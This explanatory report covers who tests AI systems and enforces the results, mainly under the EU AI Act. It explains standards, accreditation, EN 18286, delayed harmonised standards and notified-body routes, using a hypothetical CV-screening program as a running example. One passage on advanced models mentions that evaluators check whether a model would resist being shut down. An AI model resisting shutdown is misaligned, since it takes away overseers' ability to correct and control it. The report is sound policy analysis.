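# Who can test AI systems and enforce the results: standards, facilities and legal duties in national and regional AI governance

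## From a legal requirement to a test result: the steps and the bodies involved

Governments regulate AI through laws, national strategies, purchasing rules and agreements with developers, and many of these texts call for testing. *AI evaluation* is the empirical testing of a model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, among them the European Union, Japan and Kenya, for provisions on general-purpose AI. This category includes *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions on evaluating such AI or checking claims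 about it. Of these 136 provisions, six were in binding law.

Before a binding provision can lead to a test, somebody must decide what to measure and which score counts as a pass, and whoever runs the test needs skill, equipment and access to the system. Somebody must then report a failing score to an authority that can act on it. Regulators of toys, medical devices and other products had institutions for these steps long before they turned to AI, and lawmakers have borrowed heavily from those institutions in writing AI law.

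In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a program that reads CVs and sorts job applicants into those to interview and those to reject. The law in the country of sale requires hiring software to be "accurate and robust".

### From "accurate and robust" to a number

That law creates a *binding duty*, an obligation on a named party, here the company, with a consequence for not meeting it. A government strategy that promised trustworthy hiring software would not create one. The law's wording is close to that of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Act classes hiring tools as *high-risk AI systems*, which are subject to its detailed requirements because of their use or their place in a product. Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives December 2, 2027 as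 the date from which this applies to hiring tools. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

A tester cannot measure "appropriate", so a technical standard, in which experts agree on requirements and ways to check them, has to supply something measurable. For the CV program, a sensible test counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately, because the overall share of applicants sorted correctly can mislead. If only 100 of 2,000 applicants meet the job's requirements, a program that rejects everybody is 95 percent accurate but useless. LatticeFlow's *EU AI Act Candidate Screening Mapping*, a commercial test framework, takes this approach. Its accuracy check covers both overall accuracy and the direction of the errors, and its robustness check tests whether predictions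 stay the same when an applicant's data arrives in a different form with the same meaning.

Suppose the standard in the invented country sets three pass marks. The program must sort at least 85 percent of applicants correctly. It may reject no more than 10 percent of the qualified ones. When testers reword or reformat a CV without changing its content, the program's decision may change in no more than 5 percent of cases.

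Real standards may not go that far. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has advised the experts who draft standards for the AI Act. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), its researchers wrote that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They wanted general rules that require a company to show that the metrics and thresholds it picked are suitable. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain that a general standard cannot do much more because tolerance for error depends on the field. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define families of test methods and that separate profiles for each sector add the pass marks. Until there is a profile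 for recruitment, the CV company chooses and defends its own pass mark, so much of the original vagueness remains.

The experts who write these documents work on international, European and national committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, according to *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)* by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member. National bodies send experts to the international committees and run their own committees to follow the work. Germany's DIN, for example, has a committee on AI trustworthiness that follows the work of the corresponding European group. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project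 pages for accuracy and robustness, the two words in the invented law, both give August 4, 2026 as the starting date, so this work is very recent.

Standards are normally voluntary, but a law can make them mandatory or reward those who follow them. The EU offers a reward through *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (a *presumption of conformity*). The burden of proof then falls on public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

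### Who does the assessing

With pass marks in hand, someone has to check the program against them. This is *conformity assessment*, which ISO/IEC (2020) define in their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The demonstration can also come out negative. Several activities fall under the term, and people often confuse them:

- Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. "The program wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified applicants" is a test result.
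- An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor might check whether the company kept its test records and followed up complaints from applicants.
- Certification is a statement by an independent body that the object meets the requirements. When the company issues such a statement about its own product, the correct word is declaration.
- *Accreditation* is a formal confirmation, by an authorised body, that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated task. Its subject is the assessor, never the CV program.

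AI evaluation only partly overlaps with this list. A researcher who probes a model to see what it can do, without checking it against a requirement, is evaluating the model but not assessing conformity.

The other distinction is who does the assessment. In *self-assessment*, also called first-party assessment or internal control, the company that makes the system checks it. This is still self-assessment if the company hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. In *third-party assessment*, a body independent of both the maker and the user checks the system. ISO/IEC place second-party assessment between the two. It is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a large employer that tries out the CV program before buying it. Their examples also include government purchasers and consumer-protection regulators.

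The law or the customer decides which of these applies. Under ISO's neutrality principle, as ANSI explains in its training material, conformity assessment standards may not require a third party. A company knows its own system best and already has full access to it, but it also benefits if the system passes. Governments have mostly accepted that risk. Of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some offering both. Where EU law requires a third party, the assessor is usually a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

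### Who checks the assessor

Suppose the invented law requires an independent laboratory. The laboratory applies to an accreditation body. IAS, one such body, sets out the usual steps on its *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* page. The laboratory lists the tests and methods it wants accredited, brings its operations into line with the relevant standard and submits its documents. Assessors then examine its management and technical competence, and the laboratory must correct any shortcomings before it is accredited.

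The list of accredited tests matters more than the laboratory's name. In June 2026 the Polish research institute NASK announced that its facility had met the international standard for laboratories (*The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation*, 2026). The accreditation covers security tests for internet-connected consumer devices. Although the facility's name includes "AI", the accreditation does not show that it can measure the accuracy of a CV program.

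Accreditation bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and may undergo peer review by regional and international accreditation organisations, according to ANSI. This peer review is the last check in the chain, and mutual recognition across borders depends on it. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, sums up the principle of mutual recognition as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Since January 1, 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the recognition arrangements, replacing separate bodies for certifiers and laboratories, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* page.

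### Why a certified company is not a tested model

Four standards come up again and again in AI assurance, and each applies to a different kind of organisation.

- ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or use AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which ISO/IEC (2023) expect the organisation to establish, maintain and continually improve.
- ISO/IEC 42006 is for the certifiers that audit those management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) wrote it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. It covers such matters as auditors' competence, the time an audit should take and later surveillance.
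- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories. ISO/IEC (2017) set requirements in it for their competence, impartiality and consistent operation.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for certifiers of products, processes and services. Some schemes under it combine initial testing with later checks on samples from the open market, according to BSI, the British standards and certification organisation.

The word "certified" can leave it unclear whether a company is well run or its product performs well. UKAS has accredited BSI to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the first such accreditation UKAS has granted. If the CV company obtained a certificate from BSI, UKAS would have checked BSI, and BSI would have checked how the company manages AI. ISO would have played no part, because it does not certify anyone. An auditor might well read the company's test reports, but nobody would have had to run the current version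 of the CV program on a set of applications and compare the score with a legally recognised pass mark.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act also differ in purpose. The standard is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" (ISO/IEC, 2023), whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals, such as the applicant whom the program wrongly rejects. The JRC researchers therefore judged that the standard was not aligned with the Act's objectives and approach, though they thought some of its clauses could be reused. The European Commission has asked for a new quality-management standard instead. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still some evidence that a company has orderly processes, and a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can include a management audit alongside product tests.

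### The test, the result and the sanction

The laboratory assembles 2,000 CVs, and experienced recruiters agree on which 1,000 of the applicants are qualified. The company supplies the same version of the program that it sells. The program wrongly rejects 80 of the qualified applicants, or 8 percent, and wrongly accepts 150 of the others, so it is right in 1,770 cases out of 2,000, or 88.5 percent. Both percentages pass. The testers then reword every CV, and the program's decision changes in 120 cases. That is 6 percent, above the limit of 5 percent, so the program fails on robustness.

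A second laboratory with a different sample could plausibly pass the program that failed here, because with 2,000 CVs the 95 percent confidence interval around that figure runs from about 5 to 7 percent. Results can also vary because many AI systems give different outputs on identical inputs. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random settings and software versions, but then the test no longer resembles real use. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards stop requiring identical outputs and instead require stable measurements, with confidence intervals and a report of how far results vary between runs and hardware set-ups. The standard would also have to specify how to treat a borderline score.

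What happens after a failed test depends on who ran it. Under self-assessment, the company may be the only party that knows about the failure. An independent certifier can refuse a certificate, or suspend or withdraw one it has already issued, but it cannot fine the company or take the program off the market. A *market surveillance authority*, a public authority that checks products already on sale, can do both and can also order corrections. Passing a test does not settle the legal position either, because, according to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

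### Advanced models do not fit the pattern

The CV program has one stated use and a short list of requirements, so product-style testing suits it fairly well. A general-purpose model has no single use to test for. Evaluators of the most advanced models want to know, for instance, whether a model would help an attacker break into a network, or whether it would resist being shut down. They often need *pre-deployment access*, which lets outside evaluators examine a model before the developer releases it. Much of this work is done by *AI safety institutes*, government-backed bodies that go by various names.

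The methods for such work are unsettled. Bisconti and Galisai point out that benchmarks often reward surface pattern-matching, and that harmful behaviour can emerge from a particular combination of prompts and tools that no single score would capture. They conclude that evaluators need families of tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). These tests are hard to specify precisely enough for two laboratories to reach the same result, and results soon go out of date because developers update their models often. Accreditation is also difficult, because an accreditation body confirms competence in listed methods, and there is little to list where the field has not agreed on a method.

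Pass marks are even rarer. Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen kinds of mechanism in their 136 provisions. Some, such as safety testing and red-teaming, generate evidence about what a model does, while others, such as audit and certification, check an existing claim. Safety testing was the most common, with 21 provisions. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it, appeared twice. Most provisions name a test without specifying the threshold, the benchmark or the conditions for failure, so an evaluator can produce a detailed and useful report without anyone being able to say whether the model passed.

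A high-risk system such as the CV program may run on a general-purpose model, and the JRC researchers expect the standards for high-risk systems to cover this case.

### Five questions, and two kinds of gap

The steps in the invented case translate into five questions for any law, strategy or agreement that calls for AI testing:

1. Who is bound, and by what legal force?
2. What defines the test?
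3. Who may test, and who checks the tester?
4. What facilities, staff and access exist?
5. What follows a failure?

Weak answers fall into two groups that need different remedies. A *capacity gap* is a lack of the staff, money, methods, facilities or access needed to carry out a test. The invented country would have one if its regulator could demand a robustness test but no laboratory had the CVs or the engineers to run it. An *authority gap* is a lack of legal power to require a test or to act on its result. A well-equipped national institute would have this gap if it measured the 6 percent but could only publish it, and a larger budget would not help. Missing access can involve both gaps, since a laboratory may need equipment to connect securely to the program, or a change in the law if the company may lawfully turn it away.

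Schwab and colleagues conclude that the most important gap outside the EU is "a gap in authority rather than in capability". Eleven of their jurisdictions have an evaluation body, and only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. Their claim about authority is firmer than their claim about capability, because legal texts show fairly directly which powers a body holds but much less about whether its staff could carry out the tests. A lack of power can also hide a lack of capacity, since an institute that tests only the models companies volunteer never has to find enough people to test all of them.

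## The European Union's technical standards for high-risk AI systems

The EU has more legal authority over AI companies than most jurisdictions, because its AI Act binds them and provides for fines. But since the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, the EU has lacked technical standards that companies and testers can use to check a system. The Commission cited the first such standard in October 2026, but it covers how a company is managed rather than how its AI system performs.

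Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in event logs, give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for meeting these requirements reliably. None of these articles contains a test method, because since 1985 EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, an arrangement known as the New Approach.

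### From the request to the presumption of conformity

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It issued the first one for AI in May 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and an amended one in 2025 to match the final law. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has existed since June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.

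In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven officials as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. It said the observers explain the law and point out early any problems that would later block a standard, but do not vote or write the text.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment. The working group deals with the comments, the national members normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard. The ratified standard does not yet have legal effect under the Act.

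The Commission then assesses the draft standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must fit EU law and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality-management standard can hardly meet that criterion, since Article 17 is about the company. For the AI standards, the Commission decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants. About a dozen officials tested the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

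If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Article 40 then gives providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. A provider may instead prove compliance another way, and an authority may still show that a system breaks the law even if it follows the standard. If the European Parliament or a member state thinks a cited standard does not meet the requirements, it can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

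### What EN 18286 proves

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all these stages. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on July 12, 2026, and cited on October 14 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

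EN 18286 gives companies a standard to follow in meeting Article 17, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything". Article 17 requires procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The company that sells the invented CV program can now build those procedures to the standard. Its files would show who must test each new version, who signs off the result and who answers complaints. An authority that considered the arrangements inadequate would have to show why.

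The company's quality-management files, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not show that the AI system is accurate. Article 17 requires the company to have testing procedures, while Article 15 covers the system's performance. The company also needs separate evidence for risk management, data, logging and human oversight, even where its quality procedures mention them.

Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 covers Article 17, so applying it alone does not meet this condition.

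### The standards still in draft

After EN 18286 appeared, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg public website on quality and standards, counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The count of 18 overstates how far the work has progressed. Among the major documents on the published list, three are technical reports, which set no requirements, and a fourth covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. Only EN 18286 addresses one of the articles above.

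The table gives the position at that time, with the October citation added. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts; technical report on data governance published in 2024 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
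| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Other parts of the same "AI trustworthiness framework" | In development; German projects on both date from August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Draft; technical report published in 2024 |

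In late 2025, when the quality-management draft was in public enquiry, the risk-management draft was expected to follow soon, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Providers have another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on products with digital elements, and meets its requirements also counts as meeting that part of Article 15. The standardisation request covers only high-risk systems, so general-purpose models have no harmonised standard.

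### Why accuracy has no pass mark

Accuracy is harder to standardise than quality management. Article 15 does not specify how to measure it and requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks.

In the laboratory's sample of 2,000 applicants, half of them qualified, the hypothetical CV-screening program wrongly rejected 8 percent of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepted 15 percent of the others. It shortlisted 1,070 people, of whom 920, or 86 percent, were qualified. If an employer runs the program, with the same error rates, on 2,000 applicants of whom only 100 are qualified, the program shortlists 92 of them and 285 of the other 1,900, so only 24 percent of the shortlist is qualified. If a rule required 80 percent of a shortlist to be qualified, the program would pass in the laboratory and fail at the employer's.

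The company might respond by raising the score that an applicant needs. If the program then wrongly accepted only 5 percent of unqualified applicants but wrongly rejected 20 percent of qualified ones, overall accuracy at this employer would rise from 85 to 94 percent. The change would help the company meet a pass mark for overall accuracy, even though another 12 qualified people would lose their chance of an interview.

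A horizontal standard, which applies across all sectors, can still define the formulas so that two laboratories calculate the same thing. It can require the provider to report the two kinds of error separately, and to give separate results for men and women or for different age groups. It can also require test data that the developers did not use for training, with a mix of cases close to the intended use, and require the provider to set its limits before the test.

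A technical standard cannot sensibly set how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many. That depends partly on facts about recruitment, such as how often human recruiters turn away qualified people, and partly on how to weigh an applicant's lost chance against an employer's time. A committee of engineers has no special competence to weigh those interests. The balance also differs by field, as Bisconti and Galisai pointed out. The reference answers can be unreliable too. If experienced recruiters disagree about one CV in ten, testing a system against a 5 percent error limit mostly measures its agreement with the recruiters the laboratory hired.

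The people writing the standard therefore face conflicting expectations. The Commission's checklist calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, while the general rules that the JRC researchers favoured would let each provider choose and justify its own thresholds. An assessor can check whether a provider has given its reasons. But two companies could each reason carefully, settle on limits of 8 and 20 percent, and both claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that found 20 percent unacceptable would have to prove its case without a numerical limit in the standard to cite.

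Sector-specific rules could supply the number. In 2026, EU legislators told the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. Recruitment has no such product law, so that request will not help with the CV program.

### Late standards and new dates

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the second request extended it to August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. A Council of the EU document projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, providers would have received some of the standards after the obligations began.

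The standards bodies tried to speed up their work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the bodies' technical board decided on September 30, 2025 to stop registering AI projects unrelated to the request until the requested drafts had been through public enquiry. In mid-October the board adopted exceptional measures that allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote. According to a later issue of the newsletter, JTC 21 then set strict time limits for handling comments, and the Commission agreed to assess every requested standard before the enquiry.

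Legislators changed the dates anyway, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated July 8 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The preamble attributes the change to delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities. This is the legislators' own explanation, but the Council timeline supports the part about standards.

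A company that sells the CV program before December 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk rules for that design. The rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it may keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Because of the postponement, hiring tools first sold during the additional sixteen months may also never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030.

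The new dates are fixed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules until standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Legislators removed this condition, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. Legislators wrote in the preamble only that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time".

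It is doubtful that the remaining standards will arrive by then. EN 18286 took about a year from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter public enquiry by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before December 2, 2027. Later standards may move faster because the Commission now checks drafts earlier, but the work on accuracy and robustness is far behind.

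### The fallback in Article 41

If the standards are not delivered or are inadequate, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as *common specifications* under Article 41. It adopts them as implementing acts after consulting an advisory forum of industry, civil society and academics. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards.

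The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a standard and the request has failed. A request fails if no standards body accepts it or delivers on time, or if the resulting standard does not comply with the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to add one within a reasonable period. If it later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. A provider may depart from common specifications but must then justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

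The missed deadlines seem to satisfy the delivery condition for common specifications, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred standards that reflect a consensus of industry and society, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It also said it might fill gaps with guidance. Guidance would help companies plan, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity. Setting the pass mark would be no easier with common specifications, though a public authority would set it openly.

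### Private committees and public law

Some critics argue that private bodies should not write these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private organisations develop AI standards without enough openness or accountability. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group argued that the drafting of any text with legal effects should meet the rule-of-law principles that apply to other EU law.

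The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal, after the Commission has reviewed it. This defence is reasonable for a standard on, say, the format of an event log, but weaker for one that affects how much error an applicant must tolerate. The Commission can reject a draft that conflicts with the Act, but it says it may not interfere with technical content that complies with the law, and several quite different rules on accuracy might comply.

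The complainant also said that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The evidence for and against this is poor. The Commission has no official figures on who the JTC 21 experts work for, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That result depends on who responded, and "independent" may include consultants with industry clients. The complainant had asked that consultants disclose their clients.

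Headcounts also don't show what it costs to take part. In slides for a standards-body seminar, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford it. National bodies cast the votes, so the confederation would need an expert in each of the 34 members of CEN and CENELEC, and it does not have that many. It also says its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". EU money makes up for some of this. ETUC receives an average of about €366,000 a year for standards work of all kinds, and the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million. Some of these groups do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

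The Commission does not consider industry's large role a fault, because companies are the main users of the standards and have much of the expertise. It rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning such people, but it does not explain why the public should not know who employs them.

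Critics have pursued their complaint about secrecy further than any other. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for minutes and affiliations, the department in charge answered that it did not receive minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations, although five officials in its AI unit have access to JTC 21's online folders. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. However, the committee has already made most of its choices by that stage.

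The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed this point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of November 25, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office published the request on November 27 as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission,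 which funds part of the European standards system but does not control the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC.

Readers also have to pay for most standards. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, which is a small sum for a manufacturer but less so for a charity or a rejected applicant who wants to know what the law requires. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, called for easier public access in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. Standards bodies get part of their income from these sales, so free publication would require someone to replace that money. Following the 2024 judgment, the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since October, these have included EN 18286, but not the drafts on accuracy, robustness or risk management.

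## Certifiers and test facilities in the European Union

The AI Act requires a company that sells a CV-screening program to assess the program itself, so the company does not need a notified body (an outside assessor). Notified bodies matter for a smaller group of systems, mainly biometric tools and AI in products such as medical devices. In late 2026 the EU was still appointing the authorities that approve these bodies.

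### The routes in Article 43

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the conformity assessment procedure for a high-risk system depends on why the system is high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of use, and for seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, the provider must use the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The provider of a CV-screening program, for example, may pay a laboratory to test it, but the result is only added to the provider's own file.

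The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification of people, sorting them into categories by bodily traits, and emotion recognition. Here the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain. The standards for Articles 8 to 15 are still in draft, so if the biometric rules applied today, nearly every provider would need an outside assessor. (Systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities have separate rules.)

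Annex VII sets out the notified body's procedure. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation. It gets full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. After certification, it carries out periodic audits.

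A provider that fails this assessment gets no certificate and cannot lawfully put the system on the market. The body must give its reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. The body also reports the refusal to its supervising authority, whereas a provider that assesses itself can keep a failure private.

A third route applies to AI in products regulated under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The provider follows the procedure in the product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Most of these laws draw on eight standard modules, labelled A to H. An assessor examines the product's design in some modules and audits the manufacturer's quality system in others.

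Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, found this borrowing risky. Under some modules, nobody would have audited the organisation behind the AI. They also consider a single inspection inconclusive if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 added the audit but removed the examination of the technical documentation, which in their view would have created the opposite weakness. The final amendment, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, requires both the audit and the examination.

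| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
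| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles and machinery | Whoever the product law requires; Article 43 does not apply | Depends on the product law |

### Why few systems need an outside assessor

The Act leaves the assessment of most Annex III uses to the provider because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and a hiring tool poses different kinds of risk. The preamble describes this limit on third-party certification as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. This is somewhat circular, because certifiers will not gain much experience with hiring software while no law requires providers to submit it to them.

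A second filter applies to products. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product law also requires third-party assessment. Where the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products, the AI is exempt from all the high-risk requirements, not just from third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software. Software that guides a diagnosis belongs to the highest risk class of medical device if an error could kill the patient. But if it is custom-made, it doesn't need assessment by a notified body, because the only custom-made devices in that class that need it are implantable ones. They call this a failure of legislative design.

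Lawyers could also disagree about whether AI is high-risk in products whose manufacturers may skip the notified body by following harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act would not treat it as high-risk, because the manufacturers can avoid outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it must be high-risk, since Article 43 has a rule for this case that would otherwise be pointless. The 2026 text supports them by confirming that a high-risk classification does not remove the manufacturer's option to skip the notified body. While the AI standards are missing, however, manufacturers have to go to a notified body.

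The amendments also removed some products from the group. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Products that need outside assessment only because they might disturb radio signals are also excluded.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Articles 28 to 39 set out the procedure. Each member state appoints a *notifying authority*, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. An applicant normally submits an accreditation certificate. An applicant without one may submit other evidence of its competence, according to the text of Article 29 on the legal website Springlex. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the basis for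 Annex VII work, because that work includes examining a system's documentation as well as auditing its maker.

Under Article 31, the applicant must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. Neither the applicant nor the staff who carry out its assessments may help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, and the applicant may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It also needs enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data, even if it subcontracts part of the work.

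The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*, the notification lists the assessment activities, modules and types of AI system for which the body is competent. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. The body may start work only after that period.

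Since July 2026 the Act has contained a list of codes for these types. Eleven codes stand for product laws, three for kinds of biometric system and eight for technologies, such as AI that processes images or text. A body can therefore be designated to assess image-analysing medical devices but not emotion recognition. The newest technologies, including AI agents, share one code for everything "emerging", so a buyer can learn little from it about what the assessor can do.

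### The shortcuts of 2026

Many likely applicants are already notified bodies under product laws. The amendments let such a body submit a single application and go through one joint assessment for both the product law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once. But the joint procedure is available only where the product law provides for it, so its use depends on further changes to those laws.

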